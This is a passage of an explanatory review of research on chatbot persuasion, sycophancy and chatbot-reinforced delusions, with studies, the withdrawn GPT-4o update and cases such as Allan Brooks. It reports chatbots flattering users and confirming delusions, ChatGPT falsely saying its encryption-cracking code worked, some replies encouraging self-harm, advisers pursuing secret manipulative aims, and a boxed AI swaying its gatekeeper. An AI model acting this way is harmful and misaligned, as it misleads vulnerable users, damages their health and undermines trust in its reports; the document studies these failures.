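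The researchers compared this influence with deliberative polls to judge whether it was healthy. In such a poll, organisers measure the opinions of a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. The chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, but a control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern.

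The effects on polarization differed, however. The deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chatbots left the gap about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may tell people what they want to hear more often than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, though they didn't test this. Their participants had to discuss the assigned topic, so the experiment measured what unprompted influence can do once a political conversation starts, but not how often such conversations start.

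People who ask a chatbot for practical advice have usually chosen the topic themselves. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) studied about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances. Most asked about their household budget, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economics largely unchanged. A study that measured only opinions, as most persuasion experiments do, would have found very little effect.

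Advice is also where a hidden aim might be most useful to whoever controls the chatbot. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with secret manipulative goals moved people towards harmful choices about money and emotional problems. Chatbots given only the goal did nearly as well as those also given explicit psychological tactics.

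Shen and colleagues then had 1,035 people seek advice from GPT-4o on everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. The model had a secret incentive with some participants, such as promoting investing more money even at high risk, while with others its secret aim was to help the user. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation and learned about the incentives at the end.

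The researchers scored the conversations using four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasiveness, but the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Direct predictions by language models correlated with the change at about 0.3 to 0.5, accounting for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation.

This is the closest current research comes to Vinge's helpful prisoner. Kalla's chatbot could try to persuade people only when its subject came up, but an adviser with a hidden aim can pursue it while answering any question the user asks. A project could scan a boxed AI's messages for manipulative language, but finding none would be weak evidence that the guard's beliefs hadn't changed.

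## Why do chatbots agree with their users, and what does agreement do to beliefs?

Shen and colleagues built advisers with secret aims, but a chatbot without any aim can also change how firmly people hold a belief, by agreeing with it. Training on people's ratings is the usual explanation for this sycophancy and is partly right, but research from late 2026 suggests that much of the tendency exists before developers use any ratings.

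### From ratings to flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) argued that human ratings encourage chatbots to agree with their users. They tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often backed down from correct answers when a user asked whether they were sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants frequently discussed it as that poet's work, though they could name the right poet when asked.

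The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the chance that raters would prefer an answer. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest, and truthfulness also helped.

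Six points sounds small, but training can amplify it, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out formally. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rating-based method of post-training.) The standard version rewards high-scoring answers and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If the agreeing answer scores d points more than the disagreeing one, full optimisation changes the odds of agreement to

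odds before × e^(d/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 56% of the time, which corresponds to a d of about 0.24. A model that used to give both answers equally often will agree 56% of the time if β is 1, but 92% of the time if β is 0.1.

A chatbot trained on human ratings has to generalise from its training examples. Raters often prefer agreement because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) suggest that a chatbot may still learn from these ratings to associate agreement in general with reward, which would lead it to agree with users who are wrong.

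### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version didn't only flatter people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. (The March update that may have set off the Spiral Personas was an earlier one.)

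The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

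OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reaction. A trial of whether users like a model is badly suited to catching flattery, since they may like the model because it flatters them.

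By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

### Are the raters to blame?

The GPT-4o episode suggests that user feedback can make sycophancy worse, but not that sycophancy starts there. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for its origin in three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. They ran three tests of sycophancy on each model.

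When the models had only learned to predict text and imitate sample answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Even models trained only to predict text sided with the user's stated opinion about 72% of the time when choosing between two options, perhaps because a text that opens with one set of views usually continues with them.

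These results don't rule out raters as a cause. OpenAI says the sample answers it uses come from people or from existing models, so a new model could pick up earlier raters' tastes by imitating a chatbot trained on their ratings. Commercial chatbots are also much larger than the models in this study, and their training data differ.

Raters also differ in how much they favour agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of ratings. In the one that Sharma and colleagues had used, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was only 1.5 points in a collection with raters from five countries. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, these international raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer, while visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing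 chatbots, favoured the more agreeable one by 23.4 points.

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. In the same study, a small model trained with judges that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when it was trained with judges that played them down. Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, a matching profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Profiles seem to make chatbots more likely to agree with users, although they had hardly made chatbots more persuasive about politics.

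### How much do current models agree?

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how closely a model's answers follow the user's view on 349 factual claims, for example about social media and teenage anxiety. AI judges estimated how likely the user seemed to find each claim, and how likely the answer made it sound. The score is 100 times the slope s in

log-odds in the answer = a + s × log-odds in the user's message,

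where a depends on the claim. At a score of 0, the user's view makes no difference. Suppose a model gives a claim 50% when a neutral user asks. If its score is 28, it will give the claim about 65% when the user seems 90% sure, and if its score is 70, about 82%.

The table gives scores from August 2026.

| Model | User asks a question | User sets a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
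| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

All 18 models in the study deferred more when the user gave them a task. Going along with a premise is often harmless, as when a student asks for one side of a debate, so the researchers counted only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered. One example is a doctor who misreads a patient's symptoms and asks for a report supporting discharge. The scores on these tasks depend heavily on which AI judge assigns them, but the ranking of the models is fairly stable.

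Averages also hide how much chatbots defer to users when people most need independent advice. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that when a user stated an opinion fairly confidently, ten recent models' answers shifted about 40 percentage points more on questions they answered inconsistently than on those they answered consistently. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, and its answers didn't shift on either kind of question.

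Some tests count good behaviour as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) re-examined 40 cases that one popular test had flagged because a model changed its answer, and found that nine were valid corrections. Yang and colleagues used another test that counts any warmth against a model, even when warmth is appropriate, so part of what they measured may be ordinary politeness. The wording of a test also affects its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when users phrased a view as a question instead of an assertion.

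### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

In their most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot. The researchers set up one version to affirm the user's actions about as often as commercial chatbots did, and another not to. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing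 to use it again.

In another experiment, 801 people read replies about an invented conflict. Flattering replies had about the same effect whether the researchers attributed them to an AI or to a human. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the affirming chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain why it made users surer of themselves.

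However, these experiments compare flattering replies with more critical ones, so they can't show whether flattery made people surer or criticism made them less sure. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that received no advice. The study's 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one.

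The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, it lost most of this moderating effect but still didn't clearly polarize people compared with no chatbot.

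Even a flattering chatbot probably mentions things that people had overlooked, and in an investment decision those can outweigh the flattery. A chatbot that hears one side of a quarrel has fewer facts to add. The two studies also seem to disagree about whether people like sycophancy, perhaps because they tested different amounts of it. Cheng and colleagues compared a typical level of flattery with a low one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical level with a very high one, and their participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. People may prefer roughly the amount that companies now supply.

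A chatbot can also mislead people without flattering them, through the examples it picks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another sequence. Someone who guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel that the guess was confirmed, although 8-10-12 fits both rules.

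Of those who used ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who got random even numbers. Confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 with GPT-5.1 and fell by 57 with the random numbers. More people dropped out of the random group, which may have affected the comparison, but the difference is large. The puzzle is also far simpler than most of the beliefs people bring to a chatbot, and it matters far less to them.

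### Agreement in a persuasive conversation

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion and sycophancy in the same conversations. They asked 616 British adults whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their views without an AI.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Shift compared with the control group | Conversations with sycophancy |
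|---|---|---|
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" | 87% |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" | 87% |
| No position | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" | 98% |

GPT-4o could take a position and be sycophantic at the same time, such as by praising a user's insight before gently disputing it. Sycophancy had no detectable link with how much users' opinions changed. But it was associated with users feeling more strongly that the AI shared their views, being in a better mood, and rating the AI as more persuasive. People therefore seem to be poor judges of how much these conversations influence them.

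The researchers didn't assign sycophancy at random, and only about 40 conversations lacked it, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also measured people's opinions but not their certainty, which agreement might affect more.

### How much should agreement count?

A simple calculation shows how agreement can mislead someone who reasons carefully from a wrong assumption. Suppose that a user gives 20% to the idea that a colleague is sabotaging their work. The odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The user wrongly thinks that the chatbot agrees with true ideas twice as often as with false ones, so each agreement doubles the odds. After five agreements, which the user treats as independent, the odds are

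0.25 × 2⁵ = 8,

which is a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. If the chatbot would have agreed regardless, each agreement multiplies the odds by 1, and the user should still be at 20%.

The user overrates the chatbot's ability to tell true ideas from false ones, and also counts the same opinion five times. Even if the chatbot were as discerning as the user thinks, five replies to the same story might add up to little more than one judgment, and one doubling would take the user only to 33%.

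When a chatbot usually agrees, users can learn much more from its disagreement than from its agreement. Suppose it agrees with 99% of true ideas and 95% of false ones. A user who thinks an idea has a 20% chance of being true should raise that to about 21% if the chatbot agrees, and lower it to about 5% if it disagrees.

### A belief spiral without a plan

The user in this example keeps the same question throughout, but in a real conversation each side responds to the other. The result can be a belief spiral, a loop in which user and chatbot reinforce each other until the user holds a false belief with growing confidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this process with the following assumptions:

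- There is one fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the user starts at 50%.
- In each round the user states a view, with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
- The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports on one of them.
- With probability π it gives whatever report best supports the view the user just stated, even if it has to make the report up. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two at random.
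- The user updates by Bayes' rule, believing that the chatbot is impartial.

A spiral counts as catastrophic if the user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Each report for the false side multiplies its odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more reports for the false side than for the true one. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot always flattered, half of the simulated users became sure of the falsehood and the other half became sure of the truth. Even a 10% chance of flattery (π = 10%) measurably raised the rate of catastrophic spirals.

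Restricting the chatbot to true reports helped but didn't end the spirals, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. Moderate flattery put warned users at more risk than constant flattery, because they soon noticed constant flattery. For these users, a chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that made up false ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

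The "ideal" users in the basic version calculate correctly but start with a false belief about the chatbot. They also never ask a friend, look anything up or lose interest. The simulation therefore shows that a spiral can happen without a foolish user or a scheming chatbot, but it can't show how common spirals are. Chandra and colleagues cite test results of 50% to 70% as a rough guide to π, the chatbot's rate of sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths report that models in that test gave in to users in 58.2% of cases but went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

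Batista and Griffiths also proved that individual users can grow more certain while the average belief across all users stays the same. This happens when a chatbot draws its examples from whatever hypothesis the user states, and users state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. For example, if 100 people start at 50 on an attitude scale, and half end at 95 and half at 5, the average is still 50. Most persuasion experiments compare averages, so they would find no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann's method can detect this pattern because they recorded which way each person initially leaned.

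### Does agreement count as persuasion?

In the AI-box argument, the AI has a goal and persuades a resisting person to go along with it. A sycophantic chatbot may have no goal, and the person doesn't resist because the chatbot is strengthening a view they already hold. This is still persuasion, since it changes the person's beliefs. Someone who is 89% sure that a colleague is sabotaging them may do things they wouldn't do if they were 20% sure.

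Flattery is a different skill from the one measured in experiments with debaters and canvassers. Those persuaders had to win people over to a position someone else had chosen, whereas a flatterer needs very little eloquence. Chandra and colleagues compare the effect to the "yes-men" around powerful people and the flattery that drives King Lear mad. Before chatbots, few people could afford a yes-man, and most friends eventually get bored or object.

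It is less clear whether a chatbot's agreement is manipulation. The user may mistake it for an independent opinion, but possibly nobody intended that. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger when a company knows users make this mistake and leaves the chatbot unchanged because they keep coming back.

A sycophantic AI in a box would agree with whatever its gatekeeper said. This could help keep it contained if the gatekeeper said the box must stay shut, but a gatekeeper who wondered aloud whether the confinement was cruel could become surer of it with each conversation. LaMDA had agreed with Blake Lemoine in much the same way. One check would be to have two gatekeepers express opposite views to the AI in separate conversations. If it agreed with both, its agreement should not count as evidence for either view.

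## What is known about delusions reinforced by chatbots?

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, went through something like the belief spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated. He spent 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 talking with ChatGPT about a mathematical discovery that didn't exist. He wrote about 90,000 words and received more than a million in reply. The whole transcript survives, and Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* analysed it in *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* (2025), which DT Next reprinted.

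### From pi to a warning for the NSA

It began when Brooks asked ChatGPT for a simple explanation of pi, after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about memorizing 300 of its digits. The conversation moved to physics, and Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, sees this as the point where ChatGPT went from giving fairly straightforward and accurate answers to flattering him.

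Within eight hours of the first question, ChatGPT had described one of Brooks's vague ideas as revolutionary. Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci.

Over the three weeks, Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack standard encryption. They made little progress, but ChatGPT falsely told him they had worked, and Brooks lacked the training to notice. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom the reporters consulted, saw that the precise technical meanings of words were being mixed with looser ones.

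The invented success led Brooks to warn security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), that the world's encryption was broken. ChatGPT drafted the messages, and only one person replied. ChatGPT told him that the silence showed how serious the findings were, and that a security agency was probably watching him. By then he was skipping meals and sleeping little, and some of his friends believed in the discovery too.

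Brooks's delusion ended when he described the work to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used for his job. Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he is now suing OpenAI.

Gemini probably wasn't a better judge than ChatGPT. When Hill and Freedman gave a Gemini model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the original conversation to continue, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Brooks's one question to Gemini helped him more than the 50 he had asked in the original conversation because it presented the whole claim at once, without the hundreds of small steps that had led up to it.

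### Other cases from 2025

A Mr. Torres talked with ChatGPT about the nature of reality. He too had no relevant history of mental illness, according to the *New York Times* report excerpted by Longreads (2025). ChatGPT told him that the world had been "built to contain" him, and that he was waking up. Torres asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely, and ChatGPT assured him that he would not fall. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the delusion lifted after he asked follow-up questions. Yudkowsky told the reporter that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user".

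Some cases ended in death. In August 2025 the family of a 16-year-old boy who had used ChatGPT for several hours a day sued OpenAI after he killed himself. That November two legal groups filed seven more lawsuits against the company, alleging harms that included delusions and suicide. A complaint gives only one side's account, and a suicide involving a chatbot does not necessarily involve delusion.

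Transcripts like Brooks's are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote and in what order, but not of what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Reporters also hear mostly about the worst cases.

### How many people?

Two companies have published estimates from their own data. They count different things:

| Company | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency | 0.07% |
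| OpenAI | Weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with signs that the user had adopted such a distortion | 0.048% |

OpenAI gave its figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had clinicians review them, and used them to classify conversations. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. The first row then stands for

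0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week.

That is a count of people who seemed unwell, whatever the reason. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide, so such signs would appear every week in conversations on a service this large even if it never harmed anyone.

OpenAI also warns that it has to accept some false alarms in order to catch enough real cases. Suppose that 0.05% of users are truly in this state, and that the system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.04% + 0.03% = 0.07% of users, and three in seven of those would be false alarms. (The error rates are invented, but they show how much a tiny one matters.)

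Anthropic's figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. On the reality scale, "severe" means that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. A conversation counted as an actual distortion if, for example, the user acted on the false idea or said they now believed it.

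The 0.076% rate is about one conversation in 1,300, or 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Its closeness to OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted people by their symptoms and Anthropic counted conversations largely by what the chatbot did. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing.

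The study is more useful for understanding how distortion happens. The false idea came far more often from the user than from Claude. Typically, the user brought a suspicion, such as that colleagues were stalking them, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. The user then built on the confirmation and asked again. Most of these conversations escalated, and users seldom tested the belief against reality.

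In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion and to those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share of rated conversations with such problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in the model, the users or the mix of people leaving ratings.

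### The clinical debate

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial arguing that chatbots could push vulnerable users into psychosis. Dolan (2025) recalls in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that this sounded speculative at the time. Users and relatives have since written to Østergaard about such cases, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

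Østergaard's group later searched the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot". PsyPost reports that it found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use may have harmed 38 of the patients, 11 of them by worsening their delusions. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg", since the search could find only what clinicians had written down. He also says the study doesn't establish that chatbot use caused the harm.

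Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises an American study of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Clinicians there recorded 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use between December 2022 and April 2026, or 0.013% of patients. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the cases and was the object of the delusion in 21%, which leaves about four patients in whom it might have set off new symptoms.

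Of the 28, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggests that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, and chatbots always provide an answer. The researchers also note that 24 of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits the theory that the model's flattery did harm, but ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users over the same period, which could also explain the timing.

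"AI psychosis" is a descriptive label, not a diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, treats it as a description of reports in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened during chatbot use. Hudon and Stip (2025) also use the term in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* without proposing a new syndrome. The term is too broad for many cases, because psychosis usually involves hallucinations or disorganized thinking as well as delusions. The standard American diagnostic manual defines a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't yield to conflicting evidence.

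Brooks's case shows how hard it is to draw the line. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his transcript, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His own therapist didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks gave up the belief soon after a second chatbot contradicted it, which supports the therapist's view. But for three weeks before that, he had accepted explanations for every piece of contrary evidence.

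### Cause, amplifier or theme?

There are three rival explanations of these cases, and each predicts something different.

| The chatbot | What we should then see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the illness | People fall ill who otherwise wouldn't have, and symptoms start after heavy use | Brooks and Torres had no known history, but Vanderbilt found few such cases |
| Worsens it | Symptoms come first, deepen with use, and ease when the chatbot pushes back | Most of the Vanderbilt cases and the 11 Danish patients |
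| Merely features in it | AI replaces older themes, while the number and severity of illnesses stay the same | Another 28 Vanderbilt patients had delusions about AI with no sign that they used it |

The last explanation has historical precedent. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review, notes that people have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. A classic 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Unlike those machines, though, a chatbot answers the patient.

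Recent clinical papers mostly favour the second explanation. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with a chatbot's flattery and errors. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, describe chatbots that appear to amplify psychotic thinking. Both papers present this only as a possibility. Drugs can also be involved. The title of a 2026 case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, attributes the psychosis to a substance and only the corroboration of the delusions to the chatbot.

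Heavy chatbot use may itself be a symptom of mental illness. *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, by Wong, cites a lawsuit that describes ChatGPT answering 1,460 messages from a manic user in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes without sleep. Mania makes people talk more and sleep less, so a study that found more psychosis among heavy users would do little to prove that chatbots caused it.

Researchers could link dated chat logs to medical records to see whether symptoms or heavy use came first. A randomized trial would be better still. Companies already test new versions of a chatbot on random groups of users, so they could give some users a less flattering version and compare how many people in each group later become ill. If 3 in 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, and the usual version raises that rate by a fifth, a trial would need to follow about 2.9 million people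 for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the companies have that many users, and they would need consent to link the results to health records.

### How models respond to delusional users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. An AI model labelled each message, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of theirs. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

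The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, turned these logs into a test. They took 589 excerpts, mostly around 20 messages long, from 18 of the users' conversations. They had a newer model reply to each user message, with the original transcript up to that point as context. Another model judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion.

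Among OpenAI's models, delusional content, which includes claims of sentience as well as endorsed delusions, rose from 32% of replies with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o, then fell to 16% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 13% for GPT-4 Turbo. But newer models from other companies could still do badly. The version of xAI's Grok 4.20 that answers without reasoning first produced delusional content in 70% of its replies. Making GPT-5.4 reason for longer had no clear effect.

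A safety rule can fail when a model treats a serious conversation as fiction or role-play, as Qwen, a Chinese model, did in many of its harmful replies. Its reasoning included the rule that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but concluded that within the story the user's love made Qwen alive.

These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers picked stretches of conversation that had already gone wrong. They may also be too low for the most serious cases. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%, and Brooks's conversation was far longer, at more than 5,000 exchanges. The test also left out the memory features of commercial chatbots, and when GPT-4o answered the old messages again, it behaved much better than the original chatbots had.

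Some tests replace the fixed script with simulated users, which respond to what the chatbot says. *AI Psychosis* (2026) builds these users from real people's Reddit posts and has them talk with GPT-5 and two other models. In an earlier test of this kind, Spiral-Bench by Sam Paech, every model reinforced delusions to some extent. But a simulated user doesn't lose sleep or stop eating, which may have contributed to Brooks's delusions.

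OpenAI reports that its automated test, run on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, rated the October 2025 version of GPT-5 acceptable 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. The test applied the same guides OpenAI had used to train the model, so a high score was likely. Clinicians found 39% fewer unsatisfactory answers from the October version than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Both results show improvement, but the clinicians' ratings are the better guide to what a distressed user would notice.

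### Far from where they started, but towards what?

Brooks started a long conversation with a chatbot by asking about pi, and within three weeks he was warning the NSA. He had doubts throughout and voiced them, but he still acted on the belief. No persuasion experiment has changed anyone this much. The people who feared long conversations with an AI were right about how much such a conversation could change a person.

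The AI-box argument also requires the AI to choose what it persuades the person to believe or do, and nothing in these cases shows that. Of the 19 people whose logs Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied, nine developed pseudoscientific theories and four felt they had supernatural powers. The beliefs varied, and the user usually supplied the starting point.

The cases most like the AI box are those of users who came to believe that their chatbot was conscious and in danger. Some devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next, as others did with the Spiral Personas. One believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against AI and that he had to kill the company's employees. These users were ready to act for a chatbot, with terrible consequences in the worst case, but there is no evidence that the chatbots had tried to recruit them.

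Nobody knows whether someone could steer such a spiral towards a chosen belief, and no ethics board would approve an experiment to test it. A persuader might be able to do it by agreeing with the person and adding a little each time, without having to win an argument.

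## Does attachment to a chatbot give it influence?

People can be deeply attached to a chatbot without being deluded about it. Someone who confides in one every night might trust its advice more than a stranger's, or object when the company that runs it wants to switch it off. Experiments show that chatbots can cause this attachment, but researchers have hardly tested whether it makes people easier to persuade.

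### From television to companion apps

In 1956 the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how television viewers came to feel they knew the presenters. A host who looked into the camera and chatted as if to a friend seemed close, but did not know who was watching. Horton and Wohl called this one-sided bond a "para-social relationship".

A decade later Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords and turned the user's sentences into questions, so that "I am unhappy" might become "How long have you been unhappy?" Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

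Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI answer in detail, remember what users told them and express affection. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with it, according to an earlier study mentioned in Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). The word "parasocial", which describes one-sided bonds such as a viewer's with a television presenter, fits these apps badly because a chatbot can respond to a user's bad day and ask about it again the next evening. The bond still differs from one between two people, since the chatbot has no life outside the conversation and a company can change its character overnight.

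Attachment theory, which psychologists developed to describe bonds between infants and their carers, may fit better. Its four signs of attachment are staying close to someone, being distressed at losing them, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. Julian De Freitas, who studies companion apps at Harvard Business School, argues that users of these apps show all four. One of the supporting studies Harvard describes had only 14 participants, so it can't show how common such bonds are.

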